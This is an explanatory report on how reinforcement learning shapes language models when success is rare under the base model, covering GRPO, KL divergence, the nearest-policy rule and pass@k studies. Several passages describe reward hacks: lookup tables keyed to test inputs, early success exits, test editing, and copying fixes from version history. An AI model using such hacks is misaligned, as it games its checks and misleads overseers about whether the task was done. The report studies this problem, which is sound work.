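# Predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning when success is improbable under the base model

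## How reward training works and where the question arises

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and making the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the much longer first phase in which a model learns to continue text from books, websites and code repositories. RL with automatically checked answers is now the standard tool for improving these models at mathematics and code, according to *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a paper on training with hard problems. Many different behaviours would usually earn the full score on a task, and which one training produces matters a good deal, because a program that exploits flaws in the checker can score the same as one that solves the problem. A popular prediction is that training will produce the rewarded behaviour closest to what the starting model already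 does. This prediction is easy to understand when the starting model sometimes succeeds, but its meaning is much less clear when the model practically never does, as on tasks well beyond its present ability.

### Language models, policies and rollouts

Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on post-training, describes a language model as something that assigns probabilities to text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the output ends. The probability of a whole output y with T tokens is therefore a product:

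p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A model can give different outputs each time it is sampled on the same prompt, and practically every string of tokens has some probability, however tiny. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of tries. So any claim that a model "cannot" do something needs to specify the number of tries.

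A *policy* is a model seen in this way, as a probability distribution over outputs or actions given a prompt or situation. A *rollout* is one complete output drawn from a policy. For an agent that edits files and runs commands, the rollout is the entire episode, with every command and every result. The *base model*, written p in formulas, is the model as it stands when RL begins. (The phrase often has a narrower sense, a model fresh from pretraining. Yue and colleagues start from such models in mathematics and from instruction-tuned ones in coding; both are base models in the wider sense.)

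### From a score to an update

In the simplest setup, a program called the verifier checks each rollout and returns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. For a math problem, the verifier compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem, it runs tests. The goal of training is to maximize the expected reward, which on a given task equals the probability that a rollout passes. The objective therefore does not depend on how a rollout passes.

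The usual algorithms are *policy gradient* methods. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, reduces them to one line, which for a whole rollout reads:

Δθ ∝ A(x, y) · ∇θ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and π for the current policy. The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. The *advantage* A measures how much better y scored than an average rollout. The update makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

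The rollouts in this formula come from the current policy, which makes the training *on-policy*. A behaviour therefore has to appear in the policy's own rollouts before the reward can strengthen it directly. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead trains on outputs that a person or another model wrote, which may be outputs it would never have produced.

Methods differ mostly in how they estimate the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which became popular for reasoning tasks, compares several answers to the same question. The policy generates the answers (64 per question in the DeepSeekMath run), and each receives a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of ten answers passes, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the passing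 answer has an advantage of +3 and each failing answer has −1/3. If five pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. If none pass, every reward equals the average, so all ten advantages are zero and the reward on that question contributes nothing to the update.

When the whole answer gets a single score, GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in it. Training therefore reinforces unnecessary steps in a passing answer along with the step that solved the problem.

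### How far a policy has moved

The standard measure of the distance between a trained policy and its base model is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

D(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence of π from p is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under π than under p. Its unit is the *nat* because the logarithm is natural. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability.

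Suppose a task has only two outcomes, pass and fail. The base model passes 10% of the time and the trained policy 50%. Then

D(π ‖ p) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives a different number:

D(p ‖ π) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368 nats.

The order matters even more if the trained policy always passes. The first divergence is then ln 10, about 2.30 nats, while the second is infinite, since the base model fails 90% of the time and the trained policy never fails. Because KL divergence depends on the order, it is not a true distance, although people in the field often talk as if it were.

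Many training recipes subtract a small multiple of D(π ‖ p) from the objective to keep the policy near its starting point. DeepSeekMath used a coefficient of 0.04. This practice is becoming less common. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of the same course that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have none. A policy trained without the penalty can still stay close to the base model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained without one and found that RL reached a given accuracy on a new task with a smaller shift in KL than supervised fine-tuning did. They argue that, among all policies that solve a task, on-policy RL tends toward the KL-minimal policy, the one closest to the base model.

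### What earns the reward

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the verifier runs three tests on three short lists. The *success set*, S, consists of all rollouts that earn full reward on the task. It includes the function that sorts the list and takes the middle value, and a huge number of other correct functions that differ in method or only in variable names. It also includes a function that compares its input with the three test lists and returns the expected number for the one that matches. If the verifier checks only whether the test program finished without an error, S also includes code that exits with a success status before any test has run.

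The lookup table and the early exit are *reward hacks*, behaviours that earn the reward without doing what the designers intended. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes both as known hacks in software tasks, along with editing or deleting the tests. It also notes that training reinforces such behaviour just as it would reinforce a real solution. For example, if two of ten rollouts pass under GRPO, one by sorting and one by a lookup table, both have the same advantage of +2.

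It is not always clear whether a rollout is a hack or an honest attempt. A median function that works only for lists of odd length will pass if all three test lists happen to have odd length, and most people would call that a bug. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, distinguishes such false positives, which come from incomplete tests, from hacks in how the model gets its answer. In hacks of this second kind, the final code can even be correct. During early training and evaluation for *Maco-RL* (2026), a project on training agents across mixed tasks, models took the official fix from a repository's version history, or copied a working implementation from a build directory instead of writing one. These rollouts get full marks from a test suite that checks only the finished code, so S has to be a set of rollouts rather than a set of final answers.

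Designers can shrink the unwanted part of S. The Maco-RL team deleted the revealing history and the spare copies, and protected the test files from modification. *The Verification Horizon* argues that cleaning up the initial environment cannot remove all of the unwanted behaviour, because some of it depends on how a policy gathers information as it works.

Mathematics has a milder version of the same problem, in which a model reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, using the 25 problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts but at least once. For 24 of them, at least one passing rollout contained valid reasoning. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain why the base model could solve those 24 problems, although the count does not show what share of the passing rollouts were guesses.

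### One success in ten, one in a billion

Usually, the base model already passes sometimes. If it passes in 10% of attempts, the total probability it gives to the success set, p(S), is 0.1. A group of ten rollouts then contains at least one pass about 65% of the time, and a group of 64 almost always does, so nearly every update has passing rollouts to reinforce. These updates make passes more likely, so later groups contain more of them, and after enough steps the policy passes most of the time.

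Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts on a problem succeeds. The RL-trained models beat their base models with a single attempt, but the base models caught up once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its RL-trained counterpart. In these experiments, RL mostly made models succeed more often on problems their base models could already solve. Most of the mathematics models had trained on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, so the result is good evidence about tasks within the base model's reach but weaker evidence about much harder ones.

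Even an ordinary task can have a very low pass rate under the base model. If a task requires thirty decisions in a row, the model has an even chance of getting each one right, and any mistake makes the attempt fail, then the probability of success is 1 in 2³⁰, or roughly one in a billion. At 64 rollouts per step, training on that task alone would need about 16 million steps to reach an expected total of one pass. Until a pass appears, every rollout in every group fails, so GRPO has no signal from the task.

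If nobody has ever seen the model pass, p(S) could be one in a billion or far smaller, and a few hundred samples will not distinguish the two. Researchers working on hard problems have to use much coarser tests. *POPE* (2026), for instance, counts a problem as hard if its estimated pass@k stays near zero for a large k, up to 128 in its experiments.

Stalled tasks are a problem in real training runs. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a run on 64,000 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt at each step, and found that many prompts produced no correct rollout for long stretches of training. The problem was worse for a weaker model. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, isolated the effect in a graph-search task that their base model never solved. Several algorithms with denser rewards, incentives for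 diversity or finer credit assignment all failed to raise the success rate above zero. Adding easier examples to the training data eventually enabled the model to solve the original task.

So a policy can learn to succeed at a task on which the base model's measured success rate was zero. Does it succeed through the intended solutions or through hacks, and what wider habits or goals has it picked up during training? There are four candidate answers, and more than one could be true of the same training run.

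The outcome might depend on the base model's relative probabilities. A hack with a probability of one in a billion is a thousand times more likely than an honest solution with a probability of one in a trillion, and that ratio might be decisive even though both probabilities are negligible. The outcome might also depend on which rewarded rollout happens to turn up first, whether by luck or because the developers deliberately widened the search. It could depend on the training path, meaning the particular easier tasks, partial rewards and worked examples that made success attainable, and the order in which they came. Finally, it could depend on how the network generalizes. An update on one rollout changes the weights that produce all the others, so it also changes the probabilities of behaviour that nobody has yet sampled or scored.

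## The rule that training selects the nearest rewarded policy

A theorem supports the first candidate answer, that the base model's relative probabilities decide the outcome. Shenfeld and colleagues use the theorem to argue for RL's Razor, their name for the tendency of on-policy RL to end at the KL-minimal policy. For a single task with pass-or-fail reward, that policy has a simple formula.

### The nearest policy that always passes

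Let q be any policy that always passes, so that all of its probability lies on the success set S. For a rollout y in S, the base model's probability is the chance of passing at all times the chance of y given a pass:

p(y) = p(S) · p(y | S)

Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

D(q ‖ p) = D(q ‖ p(·|S)) − ln p(S)

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is never negative, and it equals zero only when q is p(·|S). So the KL-minimal policy is p(·|S), the base model conditioned on success, and its KL divergence from the base model is −ln p(S) nats. Rejection sampling can draw from p(·|S) without training, by running the base model and discarding every rollout that fails. In mathematics, p(·|S) is called the *information projection* of p onto the set of always-passing policies.

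In the median function example, a base model might sort the list correctly in 6% of rollouts, write a lookup table in 3%, exit early in 1% and fail in the other 90%. If we treat each behaviour as a single output, the KL-minimal rewarded policy sorts 60% of the time, uses the lookup table 30% of the time and exits early 10% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, compared with ln(1/0.06), or 2.81 nats, for always sorting and 4.61 nats for always exiting early. Even an equal mixture of the three behaviours, at 2.54 nats, is closer to the base model than always sorting is.

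The rule therefore predicts that the trained model will produce rewarded behaviors in the same proportions as the base model, rather than only the most likely one. In this example, 40% of the trained model's rollouts would be reward hacks.

### From one projection to a training run

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that training arrives at the nearest policy because policy gradient training alternates between two steps, starting from the base model. Here π_t is the current policy and Π is the set of policies the model can represent.

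1. Find the always-passing policy nearest to the current one: q_t = π_t(·|S). In practice, this means sampling rollouts and keeping the passes.
2. Find the policy π in Π that minimizes D(q_t ‖ π), and make it π_{t+1}. In practice, this means training the model to imitate its own passing rollouts.

The link to RL is a short calculation. When the reward is 1 or 0, the expected policy gradient equals the current success rate multiplied by the gradient for imitating q_t. Every policy gradient update is therefore a move toward the solution of step 2. Shenfeld and colleagues then invoke classical results on alternating projections to conclude that the policy converges to the always-passing member of Π with the smallest D(π ‖ p). Their result needs several conditions:

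- The set of possible outputs is finite. A cap on output length takes care of this.
- p(S) is above zero. A softmax gives every output some probability, so this usually holds, and the theorem makes no demand on how far above zero it is. (Whether training ever samples a pass is another matter.)
- Some policy in Π always passes.
- Π is an exponential family with full support. This means that every output has positive probability and that, apart from a normalizing constant, the log-probabilities are linear in the adjustable parameters.
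- Step 2 finds the best fit exactly every time, or its shortfalls add up to a finite total.

Shenfeld and colleagues concede that the policies a neural network can represent generally do not form an exponential family, and that this may prevent exact convergence. They present the theorem as an explanation of a bias seen in practice.

The third and fourth conditions also contradict each other unless every output passes, a problem the paper does not discuss. A policy with full support gives failing outputs some probability, so it cannot always pass. The obvious fix is to count limits of policies in Π as members of Π. The conclusion then holds for an unrestricted table of probabilities, because step 2 reproduces q_t exactly and the process finishes in one round. It can still be false for a restricted family, as a small example worked out for this report shows.

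Suppose a model writes a correct function with probability 0.2 and, independently, edits the tests with probability 0.1, and either one is enough to pass. Training can adjust only these two probabilities. Such a model is an exponential family. The base model passes 28% of the time. Among its passing rollouts, 71% contain a correct function and 36% contain a test edit, so imitating those rollouts sets the probabilities to 0.71 and 0.36. Each later round also divides both probabilities by the current pass rate, which keeps their ratio at two to one, so training ends with a correct function every time and a test edit half the time. The nearest policy that always passes would also write a correct function every time, but it would edit the tests in only 10% of rollouts. That policy is 1.61 nats from the base model, while the one that training reaches is 2.12 nats away.

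The discrepancy is larger when success is rarer. With starting probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, the alternating procedure ends with test edits in half of all rollouts, while the nearest policy would edit the tests in one rollout in a thousand. Some passing rollouts continue to contain test edits, and imitation copies those edits whether or not they were needed to pass.

### The experiments on forgetting

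Shenfeld and colleagues tried to explain forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, on picking up a can in simulation. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some by RL with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning on successful examples from other models. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained by RL kept nearly all of their scores on unrelated benchmarks, while the fine-tuned models lost much more, most of all in mathematics.

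To study convergence, they also built a toy task, ParityMNIST. A small network labels a handwritten digit, and any label of the right parity counts as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. Forgetting here means lost accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. Across methods and settings, a quadratic function of the KL divergence on the new task explained nearly all the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The same fit for the language models had an R² of 0.71. In the toy task, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure.

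A comparison of four training objectives on the chemistry questions points to the cause of the smaller shift. GRPO and "1–0 Reinforce" are both on-policy, but 1–0 Reinforce learns only from correct answers. The two offline methods, supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, use outside examples, and SimPO also lowers the probability of incorrect answers. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce reached the same accuracy as the offline methods with much smaller KL shifts. This is good evidence that sampling from the current policy, rather than learning from failures, keeps the model close to where it started.

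This comparison is weaker evidence that RL finds the *nearest* policy. The fine-tuned models were trained on answers from other sources (DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions), so RL only had to stay closer to the base model than they did. ParityMNIST allowed a stricter test, because the nearest policy can be computed for each image. Fine-tuning on labels drawn from that policy preserved more old knowledge than RL did. If forgetting tracks KL as closely as the fits suggest, RL did not reach the minimum KL.

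The paper also uses both orders of the KL divergence. The theorem is about D(π ‖ p), while the forgetting law uses D(p ‖ π), with the base model first. The order made little difference to the fit in ParityMNIST, where D(π ‖ p) had an R² of 0.93. The appendix defines the ideal labels by minimizing D(p ‖ q) over always-correct policies, but D(p ‖ q) is infinite for every such policy because the base network gives wrong labels some probability. Dropping the infinite part leaves p(·|S) as the minimizer, so both orders give the same result in this case.

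The two divergences differ in how much weight they give to which successful outputs a policy produces, and that matters more here. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits each divergence into three parts, for the overall success rate, the mix of outputs among passes and the mix among failures. The weight on the mix among passes is the trained policy's success rate in D(π ‖ p) and the base model's success rate, p(S), in D(p ‖ π). If the base model passes 10% of the time, a mismatch among the passes is multiplied by 0.1 in D(p ‖ π), and when success is very rare under the base model, the weight is close to zero. A law about forgetting based on D(p ‖ π) is therefore of little use for predicting whether the trained policy's passes are honest solutions or hacks.

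None of the experiments seems to have used a task on which the base model practically never succeeded. In ParityMNIST, five of the ten labels are correct, so uniform guessing passes half the time, and the base network had already been trained on labels of the right parity. The language-model runs sampled 64 rollouts for each of eight prompts at a time. If the average pass rate had been one in a million, only about one in 2,000 of these 512-rollout batches would have contained a pass, and a pass-or-fail reward could hardly have produced the reported gains. The same reasoning applies to the robot runs, which collected 500 attempts per iteration. The base model may well have had almost no chance of success on some individual prompts, but this cannot have been true on average. This fits the paper's explanation that sampling limits learning to outputs that already have "non-negligible probability"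 under the base model.

### Plain gradient ascent favours the commoner success

There is also a gap between the theorem and ordinary gradient ascent, and it appears in the simplest possible policy. Suppose the model is just a table with one adjustable number z_y, a *logit*, for each output, and the softmax turns these into probabilities: π_y = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z). Write J for the success rate. The gradient of J with respect to a logit is a standard result, which appears for instance in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020):

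∂J/∂z_y = π_y · (r_y − J)

The rest is a derivation from that formula. Take two rewarded outputs, a and b. The logarithm of their ratio, ln(π_a/π_b), is z_a − z_b, so under continuous gradient ascent it changes at the rate

(1 − J) · (π_a − π_b)

If a is more common than b, this rate is positive and the ratio of a to b grows. Both earn the same reward, but a appears in more rollouts, so training raises its logit more often. The nearest-policy rule requires the rate to be zero, because p(·|S) has the same ratio of a to b as the base model.

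The equations have an exact solution for the median example, with one logit for each of the three passing behaviours and one for failure. The table shows each behaviour's rounded share of the passing rollouts as training proceeds.

| Success rate | Sorts | Lookup table | Exits early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (base model) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% | 1% |

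Under the nearest-policy rule, every row would match the first. Under plain gradient ascent, sorting takes over completely in the limit. This is a good result in this example, and it occurs because sorting was the most common success at the start. If the lookup table had started at 6% and sorting at 3%, the lookup table would have taken over.

The theorem does not apply because its last condition is not met. After a single gradient step, the policy is still far from perfectly imitating its passing rollouts, and the shortfall is at least as large as the remaining failure rate. In this example, the failure rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and a sum of such terms grows without limit. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes the speed but not the direction. With large groups, it replaces the factor 1 − J with √((1 − J)/J), which is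 larger when successes are rare.

The *natural policy gradient*, a different version of gradient ascent, does satisfy the rule. It measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities rather than in the logits. In the pass-or-fail case, each output's probability changes at the rate π_y(r_y − J). The logarithms of π_a and π_b then rise at the same rate, 1 − J, so the ratio π_a/π_b stays constant. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves the general result. For decision problems with finitely many states and actions, the continuous-time natural gradient converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one, measured by a KL divergence averaged over the states the policy visits. So for a table of probabilities, RL's Razor holds exactly for the idealized natural gradient but not for idealized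 gradient ascent on the logits, even with the same reward and base model.

Several recent papers have independently derived the rich-get-richer effect. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) obtains essentially the formula above for GRPO and confirms it in a simulation with three correct outputs. The output that was most likely at the start ended up with nearly all the probability. When the three started out equally likely, chance differences in sampling determined which one came to dominate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same end point in a simplified model of GRPO, where the correct option with the highest initial probability eventually has all the probability.

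These papers attribute the collapse to different causes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes it as a structural property of maximizing expected reward. That is hard to reconcile with Müller and Cayci's result, in which the same objective leads to no collapse. Lochab and colleagues give a better explanation. Every policy that always passes gets the maximum score, so the optimization method determines which of them training selects.

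Real language models also seem to concentrate, although they are not tables of logits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built tasks with many distinct correct answers, such as colouring a graph, and a verifier that also identifies which answer the model gave. They measured the chance that two correct responses to the same question are different solutions. If training moved the policy to p(·|S) on each question, that chance would not change. It fell in 14 of 15 comparisons on Qwen2.5-3B, covering three RL algorithms and five kinds of task. In the most extreme case, the number of Python problems, out of 128, that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to as few as 22. These were held-out questions, so some of the narrowing may come from how the network generalizes. A fall in diversity also does not by itself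 establish that training favoured the correct answer that was most likely under the base model. But it is evidence against the exact rule, and it is in the direction that the logit calculation predicts.

### Adding an explicit KL penalty

With an explicit KL penalty of strength β, training maximizes

J(π) − β · D(π ‖ p)

The optimum has a closed form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

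r(y) − β · ( ln( π(y)/p(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ p(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

With a pass-or-fail reward, this multiplies the weight of every passing rollout by exp(1/β), leaves the weight of failing rollouts unchanged, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the base model passes 10% of the time, the optimal policy passes 23% of the time at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.2. At β = 0.04, the value DeepSeekMath uses, the optimal policy would fail about once in eight billion rollouts. At every β, the passing rollouts keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the base model, and as β approaches zero the optimal policy approaches p(·|S).

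With the penalty, there is therefore a single best policy, which the reward alone does not determine. Müller and Cayci show that following the natural gradient without a penalty for time t gives exactly the policy that is optimal under a penalty of strength 1/t, so training longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and the optimum π* is the posterior. Training approximates this posterior by variational inference, since maximizing the penalized objective amounts to minimizing D(π ‖ π*). A strict filter, such as a ban on curse words, fits the same scheme. It gives banned outputs zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, as p(·|S) does.

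Korbak and colleagues use this to separate two ways that training can go wrong: choosing the wrong posterior and approximating the right one badly. Both apply to the median task. If the test suite accepts lookup tables, the posterior will include them, and a better optimizer won't remove them. If the training run drifts toward whichever success was most common, it has failed to approximate the posterior. The Bayesian formula describes only the policy that training aims for, and they acknowledge that their account does not yet explain some regularities of training, such as how reward grows as the policy moves away from the base model.

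At the true optimum, the mix of correct answers to a question would match the base model's for any positive penalty strength β, and only the success rate would vary. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with penalties of different strengths and found that stronger ones preserved more of the variety among correct answers but lowered the success rate somewhat. So the runs with weak penalties had probably not reached their optimum, and the way they were optimized was still affecting which correct answers the model kept producing.

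## What it means for success to be improbable

The nearest-policy rule makes the same prediction whether p(S) is large or tiny, but training can get started only if a sampled output passes. The size of p(S) is also central to a dispute over whether RL can take a model beyond its base model at all. Part of the dispute arises because "improbable" is used for at least four different claims.

### Improbable texts, prompts and policies

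Any particular long text is improbable, even one that is typical of a model's output. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the questions that models could solve before and after RL. One of the starting models had an average uncertainty of 0.42 nats per token on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and its answers averaged 5,700 tokens. A typical answer therefore had a probability of roughly e^−2,400, or one in 10^1,000. Yet the model was right in 85% of attempts, because so many different texts count as correct that their tiny probabilities add up to 0.85. The probability of one known solution is a lower limit on p(S), but it is usually far too low to be useful.

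Success on a prompt is improbable if p(S), the total probability of all passing texts, is small. This total determines whether the model ever receives reward.

The improbability of a *policy* that succeeds on every prompt is harder to define, since the base model assigns probabilities to outputs and not to policies. The natural definition is the probability that the base model would pass every prompt with one attempt at each. With 1,000 unrelated prompts and a pass rate of 50% on each, that probability is about one in 10^301. Training can still produce such a policy, because a pass on one prompt is rewarded regardless of the results on the other 999. Among policies that always pass, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, away on each prompt.

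Finally, success might be impossible, with p(S) exactly zero. Because a softmax gives every output some probability, this almost never happens unless the sampling rules exclude outputs. *Top-p* sampling at 0.95, for example, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Suppose a problem depends on one token, and the model assigns 96% probability to the wrong token and 4% to the right one. Plain sampling succeeds 4% of the time, while top-p sampling never does. Lowering the temperature also makes unlikely tokens less likely, but not impossible. At a temperature of 0.6, a token that was 100 times less likely than another becomes about 2,150 times less likely.

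Wu et al. and Yue et al. both evaluated models with a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6, so their results depend on these sampling settings as well as on the models. Yue et al. used a temperature of 1.0 in their training runs, which makes rare tokens more likely to be sampled than in their evaluation.

### Long tasks and missing ideas

A long task can have a very low p(S) even if no part of it is hard. If an agent gets each of 1,000 steps right with probability 0.99, independently, and any mistake is fatal, it succeeds with probability

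0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.000043

or about 4 in 100,000. Always succeeding would put the policy 10 nats from the base model, but this amounts to only 0.01 nats per step.

The figure depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are fatal. Suppose the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, and the success rate rises to 0.999^1,000, or 37%, more than 8,000 times higher. (This ignores the extra steps that repairs take. Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, also have no repair.)

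Estimates of p(S) for long tasks can be far too low if they multiply an average step accuracy, because success at one step may not be independent of success at the others. For example, if one rollout in ten follows a careful approach with 99.9% accuracy per step on a 1,000-step task, and the other nine have 98.9%, the average per step is 99% but the success rate is 3.7%. That is roughly 850 times what multiplying the average would give, and nearly all of the successes come from the careful tenth.

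A task beyond human ability may have a tiny p(S) even if it is short, because it needs one idea that the base model almost never produces. Consider a proof with 50 routine steps, each 99% reliable, and one construction that the model produces once in ten million attempts. The success rate is about 6 in 100 million, and making every routine step perfectly reliable would raise it only to 10 in 100 million.

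These two kinds of task can have the same p(S) and the same minimum KL divergence and still be very different to learn. In the long task, the first mistake comes after about 100 steps on average, so even a failed rollout contains a lot of correct work, whereas a failed proof may contain no trace of the missing construction. The distinction isn't always sharp, since a new idea can be an unusual combination of familiar parts. For example, Wu and colleagues suggest that for some puzzles where RL helped most, the base model could already do the individual operations, and training made it more reliable at combining them. They did not test this hypothesis against alternatives.

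### What a finite sample can detect

Since exact zeros are so rare, Wu and colleagues set a threshold. Let s be the probability that one rollout on a question passes, under fixed sampling settings. The question is *accessible at resolution ε* if s is greater than ε. This is a fact about the model, and nobody can observe it directly. What an experimenter can observe is whether at least one of n rollouts passes, which happens with probability

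1 − (1 − s)^n

The questions with at least one observed pass make up the model's *empirical support*. A question with s = 1/n is included about 63% of the time, and one with s far below 1/n rarely is.

Seeing no passes puts an upper limit on s but no lower limit. If s were larger than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n, then n failures in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. That gives a 95% upper confidence bound:

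| Rollouts, all failing | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% |

A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem might have a success rate of one in fifty or one in 10^100, and 128 attempts are too few to distinguish these rates. Excluding rates above one in a billion with 95% confidence would take about three billion rollouts without a pass. That confidence level applies to one problem at a time. Among 1,000 problems with a true success rate of 2.3%, about 50 will show no passes in 128 attempts.

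A similar caution applies when a trained model solves a problem that its base model did not. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, calculated how often chance alone would produce such a result. (RLVR, or RL with verifiable rewards, is RL with automatically checked answers.) Suppose the base model passes in none of 256 rollouts and the trained model passes in one. If training had changed nothing, a single pass would still fall in the trained model's batch half the time, so it is weak evidence that training helped. The trained model needs five passes against none for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and seven at the 1% level.

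### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues applied these definitions to eight pairs of models, each made up of an RL-trained model and the model it started from. They sorted every question by whether both models, only one, or neither had produced a pass. Two of the trained models, ProRL-1.5B-v1 and v2, come from ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for continuing RL over thousands of steps. Several of ProRL's developers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*.

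The language-model comparisons cover six mathematics benchmarks, and all except the OLMo comparison also include tests of factual recall, science, logic and coding. The budget was 4,096 or 8,192 rollouts per question in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 elsewhere, except in the OLMo comparison, which used only 256. The last row of the table shows a vision-language model tested on mathematics problems with pictures.

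| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
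| OVR-7B (vision) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every trained model lost more questions than it gained. Sampling noise alone would produce gains and losses equally often, so it doesn't explain a split of 48 to 175, although it could explain any one of the 48 gains. If questions are independent, chance could easily produce the smaller deficits, such as 16 to 23 or 83 to 104.

The losses are also evidence about the nearest-policy rule. Wu and colleagues prove that ideal reweighting, which multiplies the probability of every passing rollout on a question by the same factor, cannot lower pass@k at any k. Pass@k fell, so training did not perform ideal reweighting on these questions. However, the proof assumes plain sampling and treats each question separately, whereas the experiments used truncated sampling on benchmark questions, where training on other problems also affects the results.

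Lucky guesses by the starting model could explain some of ProRL's losses in mathematics. Answers in AIME, an American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 uniform random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Wu and colleagues accept any rollout with the right final answer, and they acknowledge that rare false positives matter at such budgets. The starting model also spread its AIME answers more widely than ProRL did, which makes a lucky guess more likely. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems and ProRL-v1 solved 83.3%, a gap of three problems. Guessing can't explain the coding results, because a program has to pass its tests. On one version of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, ProRL-v1 lost 21 problems and gained 10.

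The clearest view of how low probabilities behave comes from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles on which ProRL had trained. Here the budgets went up to 16,384 rollouts, and three patterns appeared:

- On a dice puzzle, the base model solved nothing in four attempts per question, while ProRL solved 82%. With 8,192 attempts, the base model solved everything. On a graph-colouring task with 20 vertices, the base model went from 0% with one attempt to 90% with 4,096.
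- On Boxnet, a planning task, ProRL was still ahead at the largest budget, 49% to 35%.
- On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

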